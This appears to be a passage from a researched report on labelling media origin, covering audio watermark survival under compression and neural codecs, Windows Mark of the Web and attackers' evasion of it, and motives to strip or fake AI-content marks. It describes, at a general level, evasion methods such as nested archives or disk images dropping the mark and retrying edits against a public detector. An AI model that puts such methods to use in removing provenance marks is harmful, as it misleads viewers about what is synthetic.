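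A streaming service might therefore read the watermark without telling listeners. According to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*, Spotify has instead been working on a label that would let artists and record companies state in a song's metadata how they made it. The label would depend on the uploader's honesty even if the song had a reliable watermark.

Audio watermark detectors are no more compatible with one another than image detectors are. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* finds only ElevenLabs' watermarks, and no other company's software can read them. According to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*, written when the company still called its watermark SynthID, even Google's SynthID tools could not read it. ElevenLabs' current description of the watermark does not use that name, so it is unclear whether the technology has changed.

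If ElevenLabs' detector finds no watermark, it runs an older classifier that looks for statistical signs of the company's speech models. Either method can produce a positive result, so a positive result may be a statistical guess rather than a watermark match. ElevenLabs reports that on unmodified files the classifier has 99% precision (99% of the files it flagged came from ElevenLabs) and 80% recall (it flagged 80% of the files that came from ElevenLabs).

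### MP3, noise, speed and re-recording

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested several watermarks, including AudioSeal, the older WavMark and multiple versions of a new watermark, on 1,000 speech clips of up to ten seconds each. The table includes the version of the new watermark that best withstood compression. The detection thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked clips.

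| Change to the clip | AudioSeal detected | WavMark detected | New watermark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| removal of sound above 4 kHz | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| EnCodec, 12 kilobits per second | 99.2% | 2.5% | 97.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits per second | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
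| DAC, 8 kilobits per second | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| four newer neural codecs, 1 to 4 kilobits per second | 0.9–2.2% | 0.2–2.2% | 62.6–83.6% |

The two older watermarks mostly do well in the first five rows. The detectors found both marks in every clip even after MP3 compression to 32 kilobits per second, which is heavy for music files.

Changes of speed are harder for a watermark to survive because they shift its timing. They caused trouble for every method tested in *NeuMark* (2026). Fletcher says that the ElevenLabs watermark survives speeding up, trimming and conversion to another file type, but gives no figures.

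There is little evidence on whether watermarks survive when a clip is played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, although many voice messages would lose their metadata this way. Wen and Innuganti tested this with only five clips per watermark, too few for a reliable rate. Juvela's echo test imitates one part of the process, and its results ranged from 25% to 100%.

Wen and Innuganti also ran a much broader test of nine watermarks on speech and singing. They used 22 types of change in 109 settings, including voice conversion, which remakes speech in another person's voice. No watermark survived all 109 settings. Surviving them all is a very demanding standard for everyday use, but someone trying to remove a watermark needs only one method that works and leaves the speech convincing.

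### Compressors that rebuild the sound

A codec is software that compresses sound and restores it. MP3 stores an approximation of the recording's frequencies, with the least precision where listeners are least likely to notice. A neural codec works differently:

1. An encoder network summarises each short stretch of sound as a list of numbers.
2. The codec replaces the list with the closest entry in a learned codebook, so that it has to store only the entry's number. Many codecs then use more codebooks to correct the remaining error.
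3. A decoder network generates new sound from the chosen entries.

The number of codebooks limits how much detail a codec can keep. One version of the DAC codec that Juvela trained divides each second of audio into 75 frames and encodes each frame by choosing one entry from each of 32 codebooks. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so each choice takes 10 bits and the codec uses 75 × 32 × 10 = 24,000 bits per second. Mimi, one of the four newer codecs in the table, uses about 1,100.

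A speech codec with few bits available should use them for what listeners notice. Watermarks are designed to go unnoticed, so discarding them saves space without making the speech sound worse.

The results for the four newer codecs fit this argument. AudioSeal's detector found its watermark in 0.9% to 2.2% of the clips, close to the 1% of unmarked clips it would flag by mistake. EnCodec also erased more of AudioSeal's marks at 6 kilobits per second than at 12. But bitrate alone doesn't explain the results, since WavMark survived DAC at 8 kilobits per second but not EnCodec at 12.

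Both watermarks survived MP3 compression, which also discards sound that listeners are unlikely to notice. One reason is that their developers prepared them for ordinary processing, including MP3 in AudioSeal's case. Another is probably that an MP3 follows the original sound wave fairly closely, while a neural codec can produce a different wave that sounds much the same. Mimi's developers, for example, dropped the usual training penalty for differences from the original and relied instead on other networks that scored how real the output seemed.

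Neural codecs are attractive to people who want to remove a watermark because, as Juvela points out, many are public, need little computing power and keep the quality high. Developers also use them widely for compression and speech generation, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). An app that compressed a voice message with a neural codec could therefore erase its watermark accidentally, without the user knowing the message had one.

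An ordinary format conversion, such as from closed.mp3 to FLAC, also destroys a label, the MP3 signature. But the converter writes the letters "fLaC" at the start of the new file because a player needs them. The codec doesn't replace the watermark, because the rebuilt speech plays without one. A developer could make the codec watermark everything, but it would then mark human speech too. To mark only the recordings that had a watermark, the codec would have to check for it before compressing them.

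### Putting the watermark where codecs keep it

The new watermark in the table shows that an inaudible signal can survive a neural codec. During training, Juvela passed clips through one of the newer codecs, Mimi or SNAC, before they reached the detector. The detector then found the watermark in 83.6% of clips after Mimi and 80% after SNAC. For two codecs not used in training, the detection rates were 77.2% and 62.6%.

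Listeners compared marked clips with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.30, so the test showed no clear loss of quality. Juvela suggests that training with such low-bitrate codecs forces the watermark into a more essential part of the signal. For example, a slight change to a voice might sound natural to listeners but still be something a codec must keep to reproduce that voice.

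This watermark did much worse than AudioSeal after echo or the loss of high frequencies. Its training had included only the two codecs, so broader training might help. When clips were compressed with three randomly chosen neural codecs in a row, the detector found the watermark in only 22% of them.

Other researchers have tried similar fixes. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, put the watermark into the numbers that EnCodec uses to summarise sound. It withstood EnCodec well even before they trained it to. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) describes a watermark that resembles speech, which can be made stronger without becoming more noticeable. *VocBulwark* (2026) builds the watermark into the speech generator, and its developers report that the watermark withstands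 several kinds of neural codec.

These results make it unlikely that neural codecs rule out audio watermarks in general, but newer codecs may still defeat them. On average, the watermark in *NeuMark* outperformed AudioSeal after neural compression, but WavTokenizer, a codec that compresses speech even more heavily, still degraded it badly.

### Checking a live call

If a cloned voice on a telephone call has a watermark, the recipient's phone could in principle detect it during the call. San Roman and colleagues report that AudioSeal's detector is fast enough to check sound as it arrives. Traditional telephone lines remove most sound above about 3.4 kHz, but AudioSeal's watermark was still detectable after a similar loss in Juvela's test.

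However, the phone would need a detector for the right watermark. To check a call made with ElevenLabs' software, the recipient would currently have to record it, sign in to the company's website and upload the recording, and a scammer may already have the money by then.

Continuous checking also gives a detector many chances to be wrong. A five-minute call contains 30 ten-second clips. If the false alarm rate were 1% per clip and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a call with a real person would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. A phone would need a much stricter threshold, which would make it miss more of the watermarks that the call had damaged.

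Juvela lists sending sound over limited bandwidth among the possible uses of neural codecs. If telephone companies adopt them, the damage could get worse, because a call could erase AudioSeal's watermark before the recipient's phone could check for it.

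## The Windows label for downloaded files

Since the early 2000s, Windows has had a label for a file's origin, called the Mark of the Web. Browsers and mail programs usually add it when they save a file from the internet, and other programs apply more safeguards to files that carry it. In 2022 Microsoft began using the mark to block macros, the small programs inside Office documents, and attackers changed how they packaged their files. The mark is the closest precedent for marks on AI media, because it concerns origin rather than type and some people have strong reasons to remove it.

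### What the mark contains and who reads it

NTFS, the usual file system on Windows disks, lets a file carry extra data streams beside its main contents, much like the resource fork of an old Macintosh file. The mark is a small text stream called Zone.Identifier, whose main entry is a number for the security zone the file came from. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists five zones: the computer itself (0), the local network (1), trusted sites (2), the internet (3) and restricted sites (4). By default, only files from the last two get a mark.

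Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software, explains the system on his blog, text/plain (2016). The program that saves a file has to write the mark or ask Windows to do it, because Windows does not mark downloads automatically. Chrome asks Windows, while Firefox writes the mark itself.

Microsoft originally left the file's web address out of the stream for privacy. Saved web pages already had their address in a comment, and attackers had used Google to find comments that included usernames and passwords. The stream has recorded addresses since Windows 10.

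What happens next depends on the program that opens the file:

| Program | What it does with a marked file |
|---|---|
| Windows Explorer, starting a program | has SmartScreen check the program's reputation, runs antivirus scans, and asks the user to confirm |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | open the document in Protected View, a read-only mode that restricts what it can do; since 2022, also block its macros |
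| HTML Help viewer | shows no content until the user unblocks the file |
| Management Console, a tool for administrators | since 2024, refuses to open the file |

Most marked files open without any warning. Windows shows its own prompt only for file types it treats as dangerous, and Red Canary's *Mark-of-the-Web Bypass* notes that it identifies them by extension. The mark on a downloaded harbour.png would therefore make no difference to the user. Starting a marked program from the command line also skips the checks.

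macOS has applied a similar label, the quarantine attribute, to files from the internet since version 10.5, according to the encyclopedia article *Mark of the Web*.

### How files lose the mark by accident

Some downloads never get a mark. Lawrence found that Outlook 2010 marked an attachment if the user saved it from the menu, but not if they dragged it to a folder. For a few years, Firefox marked files that users chose to save but not those they chose to open. Microsoft's OneDrive does not mark the files it syncs.

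Other files lose the mark when they are copied to another disk. Many USB sticks use FAT32, an older file system that can't store the stream, so a file copied to one of them loses its mark. Macintosh documents lost their type codes in the same way when they were copied to a PC.

The mark can also be lost in a less obvious way, when an archive is unpacked. If somebody downloads harbour.zip, the browser marks the ZIP file. The program that unpacks it creates new files, which are unmarked unless the program copies the mark to them. Lawrence's 2016 tests found that Windows Explorer, WinRAR and WinZip copied the mark, while 7-Zip and IZArc did not do so reliably.

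Users repeatedly asked 7-Zip's developer, Igor Pavlov, to pass the mark on to extracted files, but he objected to the overhead of an extra stream for every file, according to Bitdefender's *7-Zip now supports Windows Mark of the Web security feature*. He added it as an option in version 22.00. The security researcher Didier Stevens explains that the option is off by default and that one of its settings passes the mark only to Office files. Stevens found in testing that 7-Zip recognises Office files by their extension, so under that setting a document with the wrong extension would lose its mark of origin.

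Since version 7.10, WinRAR has copied the mark's zone number to extracted files but not its web addresses (Stevens, 2025, *WinRAR MoTW Propagation Privacy*). This protects privacy and still leaves enough information for the security checks.

Users can also remove the mark by ticking "Unblock" in the file's properties, which Microsoft recommends for documents whose source the user trusts. Windows 11 itself removes the mark from a program once SmartScreen has checked it. Lawrence calls the system "valuable, but fragile".

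### Attackers respond to the macro block

Before 2022, Office showed a warning with an "Enable Content" button when a user opened a marked document with macros. Attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click the button. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove it.

Suppose somebody emails a Word document with macros, harbour.docm, and the recipient's mail program marks it. Office now decides roughly as follows:

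1. If the document is in a folder that the user or an administrator has designated as trusted, its macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the organisation has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this document's macros before the change, they run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them. The user sees a banner with no button to enable them and has to find the "Unblock" box in the file's properties.

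The change reached users of preview versions in April 2022. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft paused the rollout in early July and resumed it later that month. The main release for ordinary subscribers began on 27 July, and some business users did not get it until January 2023.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* measured what attackers did. The email security company compared malware campaigns in October 2021 with those in June 2022:

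| Type of attachment | Change in use |
|---|---|
| Office documents with macros | down about 66% |
| containers and Windows shortcuts together | up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images alone | up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts alone | up 1,675% |

A container is a file that holds other files, such as an archive or a disk image. An ISO file is a copy of a whole disc, and Windows opens it as if the user had inserted the disc. The browser marked the ISO file, but the documents inside had no mark, because CD and DVD file systems have no place to store one. Office would then treat them as local files. Proofpoint mentions ZIP and RAR archives as further ways to lose the mark, but whether they did depended on the recipient's software, since Explorer and WinRAR had for years copied the mark to extracted files.

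The timing supports the idea that attackers try harder to evade a label once it has serious consequences. Lawrence had described the trick in 2016, and the security firm Outflank had demonstrated it in 2020, but more than half of the 15 groups Proofpoint tracked using ISO files started after January 2022. Proofpoint's figures end in June, before most users had the new version of Office, so many attackers must have been responding to the announcement or to the preview.

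The percentages are less precise than they look. Proofpoint gives no campaign counts for them, and a rise of 1,675% probably started from a very small number. In October 2021 Microsoft also announced a block on an older kind of Excel macro, so the figures combine the responses to two changes. Losing the mark was only part of the new attachments' appeal, since a shortcut can start a malicious program directly, without a macro.

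Disk images did not stay popular with attackers. In 2023, ISO disk images made up only 3% of the containers and archives that IBM's security researchers saw delivering malware, and IMG disk images made up 1.39%. The researchers think email filters had probably adapted. Several groups sent OneNote notebooks with embedded files in the first three months of that year, then largely stopped around the time Microsoft blocked embedded files with dangerous extensions. The macro block had made one popular method much less useful, but attackers kept trying other file types.

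### Repairs to 7-Zip and to Windows

In September 2024 researchers at Trend Micro found attackers using a previously unknown flaw in 7-Zip against Ukrainian organisations. According to Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-0411*, the attackers put one archive inside another. 7-Zip did not pass the mark from the outer archive to files extracted from the inner one, so Windows did not treat those files as downloads. The campaign delivered SmokeLoader, a program that installs other malware.

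According to the advisory on Openwall (2025), a security mailing list, the researchers reported the flaw on 1 October 2024. Pavlov fixed it about two months later in version 24.09, released on 30 November, and the advisory became public in January 2025. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD, *CVE-2025-0411 Detail*), on 6 February 2025 the cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. CISA set a deadline of 27 February to apply the fix or stop using 7-Zip.

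The 7-Zip fix did nothing for other archive programs. ALZip, for example, needed its own patch for nested archives (Byeon, 2026). People who had left 7-Zip's option off could still lose the mark when extracting files from an ordinary archive. Faull (2022), in *Propagate Mark of the Web from archives to extracted files*, had offered Pavlov a patch that would have applied to every extraction.

Programs that read the mark need repairs too. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) warns developers not to look for the stream themselves, because Windows has a function that also considers where the file is stored. The part of Windows that opens internet shortcuts looked only for the stream, so it treated an unmarked shortcut on an attacker's server as safe and left out an important warning. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-21412, in February 2024.

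Using a shared function makes some repairs much easier. Microsoft changed the function in Windows 11 so that it treats a file inside an ISO image as having the image's mark, although the file itself still has none. Every program that uses the function to look up the file's zone gets the right answer without being updated. Repairs therefore have to be made program by program mainly when programs write or copy the mark, or read it in their own way. Social media platforms are in a similar position when each has its own rules for reading provenance marks.

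But a shared component can also fail for everyone at once. In February 2026 Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-21510, a flaw in Windows Shell, the part of Windows that opens files and folders. If a user clicked a malicious link or shortcut just once, it could bypass both SmartScreen and the Shell's own warnings. Tenable's *Microsoft's February 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 54 CVEs* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it affected every supported version of Windows and that attackers were already using it.

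That repair was incomplete, and in April a second flaw, CVE-2026-32202, needed its own fix. A third flaw followed in October (Zorz, 2026, *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)*). It let a specially made file, when opened, bypass the protections that would normally warn the user, use Protected View or block the file. Attackers exploited all three flaws, and it is unclear whether the October one came from another incomplete repair. In these cases the weakness was in how Windows handled the file, so copying the mark more carefully would not have been enough.

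### Why Windows trusts unmarked files

Windows does not mark files that people create on their own computers. An unmarked document may be the user's own work or a download that has lost its mark, and Windows generally treats both as local. Attackers therefore benefit from removing the mark. If Office also blocked macros in every unmarked document, attackers would gain nothing by removing it, but people would have to unblock their own spreadsheets.

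Microsoft has been stricter where ordinary users lose little. In 2024 attackers were sending people files for the Management Console, which can run programs. Nearly all genuine files of this type come with the computer, so Microsoft made the console refuse to open any from the internet, with no option to continue. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2024) reproduces the check. If Windows returns an error instead of a zone, the console treats the file as untrusted. But Windows classifies an unmarked file on the computer's own disk as local, without an error, so the console opens a downloaded file that has lost its mark.

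Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11, relies less on the mark. It checks the signature and reputation of all the code that Windows loads, including scripts, so even an unmarked program has to pass the check. This approach is practical for software because many publishers sign their programs. It would be much harder to apply to photographs, because few genuine ones have a C2PA manifest, and a platform that distrusted every picture without one would distrust nearly all genuine photographs.

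An attacker gains much less from forging the mark than from removing it. Under the rules Lawrence describes, a mark can make Windows trust a file less but not more. If a file on a trusted server has an internet mark, Windows treats it as coming from the internet. If a file on an untrusted server has a mark with zone 0, which stands for the user's own computer, Windows ignores that zone. A C2PA manifest can make a picture more credible, so an attacker has a reason to forge one.

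### Who writes the mark, and when

The recipient's mail program writes the mark, so an attacker who emails harbour.docm cannot remove it before sending the file. The attacker has to choose a file or container that makes the recipient's software omit, lose or ignore the mark. That usually means finding a flaw in that software, which its developers can then repair.

A mark on AI media is in the file before anyone posts it. Somebody who generates harbour.png can crop it, re-encode it or run a removal program on it before posting. If a public detector exists, they can check whether the mark is gone and try again. Viewers receive only the final version, so repairing their software can't restore a watermark that was already erased.

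The mark is also accurate whether or not the sender is honest, because the recipient's program adds it to a file it has just downloaded. If the mark is lost when the recipient copies harbour.docm to a USB stick, a colleague who later gets the document by email will still have a marked copy, because the colleague's mail program adds a new mark. A program that downloads a picture can't record its AI origin in the same way, because only the generator and its user were present when the picture was made.

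Recipients may remove the mark themselves by clicking "Unblock", either because they need a spreadsheet to work or because an attacker has talked them into it. Administrators can stop Windows from writing marks, or add a website to the trusted list without considering who else can upload files there. But the people making these choices are the ones the mark protects, and their organisation can limit those choices by policy, whereas it has no such control over a stranger who removes a watermark.

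A social media platform can come closer to the Windows arrangement by labelling the post instead of relying on the file. The platform keeps the label on its own servers, so the uploader can't remove it by cropping or re-encoding the picture. For most pictures, though, the platform has to learn the origin from a mark that the uploader has already had a chance to remove. It doesn't need that mark for media made with its own generator, such as TikTok's in-app tool, because it can record the origin when the media is made.

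## Who gains from removing or faking a mark

Someone who emails a spreadsheet usually wants the recipient to open it, so both of them benefit if its extension is right. But someone who posts an AI-generated picture may benefit if nobody finds out where it came from. Susser and colleagues point out that AI watermarks reverse the usual purpose of a watermark, which was to show that a document was authentic and so had to be hard to forge. An AI watermark shows that a picture is synthetic, so its designers have to make it hard to remove, even for the person who has the file.

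### Accidents and attacks

Most wrong type labels are accidents, such as when a server doesn't recognise an extension or a program saves a table as plain text. Nobody is trying to keep these labels wrong, so a fixed set of rules like WHATWG's can keep correcting many of them for years.

People do falsify type labels, but the file must still contain something that runs. The ILOVEYOU attachment had to be a working VBScript program despite its false .TXT, and the "GIF88" file had to contain HTML that a browser would run. A filter can look for that harmful content. Someone passing off harbour.png as a photograph, however, needs only the picture without its mark.

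A deceptive picture also has to work, in that it has to convince people, but it can still do so after its watermark is removed. Skilled attackers have removed some watermarks with very little damage, and people are so used to blurred and heavily compressed pictures online that even visible damage might not give it away.

Attackers have also put a lot of effort into evading the Mark of the Web, so strong motives are not unique to AI media. The bigger difference is how many people have one. Few people, most of them criminals, gain from disguising a program as a text file, while many more might prefer that a picture had no AI label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU, half of whom said they would view content more negatively if a label showed that AI had made it.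 An illustrator or an online shop could therefore want to remove the label without intending to say anything false.

### What removal costs

Metadata is easy to remove. A screenshot is enough, and sometimes the platform removes it automatically. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted AI-generated files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026, then downloaded the published copies where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors could read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files. On the other platforms, someone could often strip a picture's metadata just by posting and downloading it, then post the copy elsewhere.

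Some companies let users pay to remove visible marks. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* and found that nine put a visible mark on their pictures. Five of the nine let users avoid the mark by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, and how much harder depends on the watermark and the attacker's skill. But if an expert publishes a removal program, people with no special skill can use it on any picture with that watermark.

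Some of the policy documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied call for a ban on removing watermarks. Such a ban might keep removal tools out of app stores, but it would be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders and could hurt people with good reasons to remove a mark. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical documentary film-maker who wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. It warns that watermarking rules could reveal who she is, even though she used no AI. For example, the company might trace her through a mark that identified her camera or editing software.

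### Calling a real recording fake

People who falsify type labels mostly want a dangerous file to look harmless, and they would gain little from making a harmless text file look like a program. But people can gain from a false claim of origin in either direction. Someone who generates a picture of a flooded harbour may want it to pass for a photograph, and a politician caught on camera may want the recording to pass for AI-generated. The benefit liars get from being able to blame AI is called the liar's dividend.

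In 2023, lawyers for a family suing Tesla over a fatal crash wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of the company's Autopilot system. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was often the subject of deepfakes and that they could not vouch for the recordings. The judge rejected this argument, reasoning that it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said in public. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") (Βλαχάκης, 2026) mentions Tesla and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, when discussing genuine videos that people have dismissed as AI-generated.

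After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery and false narratives. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not identify the images. Some of them may well have been fake, but nobody can check the accusation without knowing which images he meant, and an accusation this general also casts doubt on genuine recordings.

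There is some evidence that false denials work. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians kept more support by falsely calling a written report misinformation than by apologising or staying silent. The tactic largely failed when the scandal was on video, but the experiments predate the spread of cheap, convincing AI video, so people may now be readier to believe that a recording is fake.

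Tesla's lawyers and Macron raised the question with a claim alone, so neither needed a forged mark. A forged watermark would help a liar more than a bare claim, because a detector's result would then seem to support the denial. Forged watermarks would become more useful to liars as people trusted detectors more.

Reliable marks could also weaken the liar's dividend. If almost all AI media carried lasting marks, the absence of a mark would be evidence that a recording is genuine, and a signed original from a camera would add to that evidence. Whether this happens depends on how many generators add marks and how many of the marks survive.

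### Checking whether the removal worked

Honest users can check a picture for a mark with a public detector, but so can someone who has just tried to remove one. Suppose a certain kind of edit removes a watermark one time in ten. Without a detector, a deceiver who edits harbour.png once has a 10% chance of success and doesn't know whether it worked. With a detector, the deceiver can make 20 slightly different versions and post one in which no mark is detected. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

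A company could keep its detector private, but then fact-checkers couldn't use it either. In October 2026, a post on X included a video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), OpenAI's public tool found a SynthID watermark in the video, which showed that it came from OpenAI's tools.

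Limiting how often people can use a detector slows the attack but can't prevent it, because a platform's labels reveal much the same information. In a 2026 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from empty accounts, waited 24 hours, recorded which ones had a label and deleted the posts. A deceiver could do the same to learn whether the platform labels a picture, which may matter more than whether a detector can find its mark.

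### Generators that leave nothing to remove

The easiest way to get an unmarked AI picture is to use a generator that adds no mark. In the 2025 survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) put a machine-readable mark in their pictures, and five of those did so only some of the time. The rate varied greatly with the kind of provider:

| Kind of generator | Number tested | Marked at least some pictures |
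|---|---|---|
| a company's own model on its own site | 10 | 8 |
| an app or site using another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| a model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 |
| an app or site that does not say whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

The survey is now out of date. It also probably missed some watermarks, because the researchers could test only for those with a public detector. In September 2026 the newer study found machine-readable marks in the output of nine of ten popular tools. The tenth, Luma, added only a visible mark.

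The rise from 38% to 90% may not mean that marking has become more common, because the two samples are not comparable. Most of the ten tools in the newer study came from large AI companies, and in 2025 eight of the ten companies running their own models already marked their pictures. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for small apps and open models. The newer study found an invisible watermark in the output of only three tools, from Google, OpenAI and Runway. Some of the others may use watermarks that the researchers could not read, but the marks found in their files were metadata, which is easy to lose.

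Companies have mixed motives for marking. Fábrega and colleagues think disclosure is unlikely to suit companies' business interests, because it may discourage people from using their tools. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly decided not to watermark ChatGPT's text partly for this reason. But marks help a developer keep its own models' output out of its training data, where it could make later models worse. A company that also owns a social media platform may want to limit its legal liability for what people post.

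Legal pressure seems to have helped. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that some of the companies Indicator tested publicly committed to watermarking only after the EU and California rules took effect. But new commitments don't add watermarks to existing images. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reports that OpenAI announced only in May 2026 that it would add SynthID to its images.

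Open models, which anyone can download, are harder to cover. The AI Act's marking rule applies to a service that runs such a model, even an open-source one, but not to the model alone. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with its own watermark and key. Even if all of them obeyed the law, a reader would have to check a picture with a hundred detectors. Somebody who runs the model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Enforcement may also be difficult, since only three of the 40 generators that the 2025 survey found through Google and Apple's App Store listed a provider in the EU.

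The share of AI pictures that have marks could be much higher than the share of generators that add them, because a few large companies probably make most AI pictures. That matters for ordinary posts, but somebody who plans to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't add marks.

### What a missing mark shows

How much a reader can infer from a missing mark depends on three quantities: the share of pictures that are AI-generated (a), the share of AI pictures that get a mark (m), and the share of marks that survive until somebody checks (s). If detectors never find a mark that isn't there, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated is

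a(1 − ms) / (1 − ams)

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 pictures on a site are AI-generated. This is plausible, since *Drowning in AI Slop* cites a June 2025 audit in which about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI-generated material. If generators mark 60% of the 300 pictures and half the marks survive, a detector finds 90 of them. Of the 910 pictures with no readable mark, 210 are AI-generated. A picture without a readable mark therefore has a 23% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 30% before checking, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated.

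The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions:

| Situation | AI pictures marked | Marks that survive | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary posts, patchy marking | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| ordinary posts, nearly universal marking | 95% | 90% | 6% |
| uploaders mean to deceive, patchy marking | 60% | 5% | 29% |
| uploaders mean to deceive, nearly universal marking | 95% | 5% | 29% |

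Better marking helps a great deal with ordinary posts. In the second row, only about one in 17 unmarked pictures is AI-generated. When uploaders mean to deceive, marking the output of almost every generator hardly helps, because so few of the marks survive.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Suppose an editor already thinks there is an 80% chance that a suspicious picture is AI-generated, and that the uploader would have tried to remove any mark. With the survival rate in the third row, finding no mark lowers the chance only to about 79.5%. The editor would learn more by asking for the original file or looking for other photographs of the same event.

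A checker could instead treat every unmarked picture as suspect. Nemecek and colleagues note that removing a mark leaves a visible absence, and Susser and colleagues argue that a system would have to penalise missing marks to deter removal. But real pictures would then need marks too, and hardly any news photographs have a C2PA manifest.

### How people read labels and their absence

Readers don't do this calculation, and a label may affect them in ways its designers did not intend. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in April 2025 in an online experiment with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU.

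Each person saw the same 24 imitation social media posts, based mostly on real ones from fact-checking sites. Half had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, usually photographs. Within each half, six posts made a true claim and six a false one. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. For every post, people had to say whether they believed the claim. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none:

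| Image | Claim | Correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | false | more |
| AI-generated | true | fewer |
| human-made | false | fewer |
| human-made | true | no clear difference |

People seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim, although it described only the image. This helped slightly when an AI image accompanied a false claim. People rejected 84.9% of such claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. With labels, they also became more sceptical of true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

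The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall, using a score called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who guessed would score about 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm overall, but it does count against the hope that labels make people think harder about what is true.

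It is less certain why an unlabelled post seems more credible. People may assume that the platform has checked everything and labelled whatever is false. They may also be watching for AI and pay less attention to ordinary tricks, such as an old photograph with a new caption. Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on headlines did not find this effect, so it may be specific to images.

People kept relying on labels when a third of them were wrong. They rejected fewer false claims with AI images than the group whose labels were all correct. Someone who removes a mark may therefore avoid the warning and also benefit from the trust that other posts' labels create.

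The experiment's exact percentages are a poor guide to real platforms because participants knew they were looking for false claims, half the claims were false, and the researchers had rewritten captions to create the true posts with AI images. Still, three quarters of those who had seen labels wanted them on social media, and about two thirds of the group with perfectly accurate labels mistakenly thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images.

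### Posts that nobody meant to deceive with

The best argument for imperfect marks is that most people who post AI media probably aren't trying to deceive anyone, so they have little reason to remove a mark. Nobody has measured their intentions, but many disclose AI use voluntarily. Earlier audits reviewed in *Drowning in AI Slop* found that posters had added most of the AI labels themselves. On TikTok accounts that published AI videos automatically, creators had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

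Suppose that of the 300 AI pictures in the earlier example, 285 come from people who don't want to deceive anyone and 15 from people who do. With patchy marking and the same survival rates as before, a detector would find about 86 of the 285 and probably none of the 15. With nearly universal marking, it would find about 244 of the 285, but still fewer than one of the 15 on average. Viewers would learn the origin of many more pictures, which is useful even if it does little to stop deception.

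People who mean no harm can also mislead viewers. Whoever made the video of the bear cub may have meant it as entertainment, but people could still take it for a real rescue, and a surviving watermark was enough to correct that mistake. In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform-applied labels on only a third of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes. Those deepfake posts had a median of 160,000 views. The EU's definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on the poster's intentions, so some of these posts were probably innocent too, and better marking and better reading of marks could have informed their viewers.

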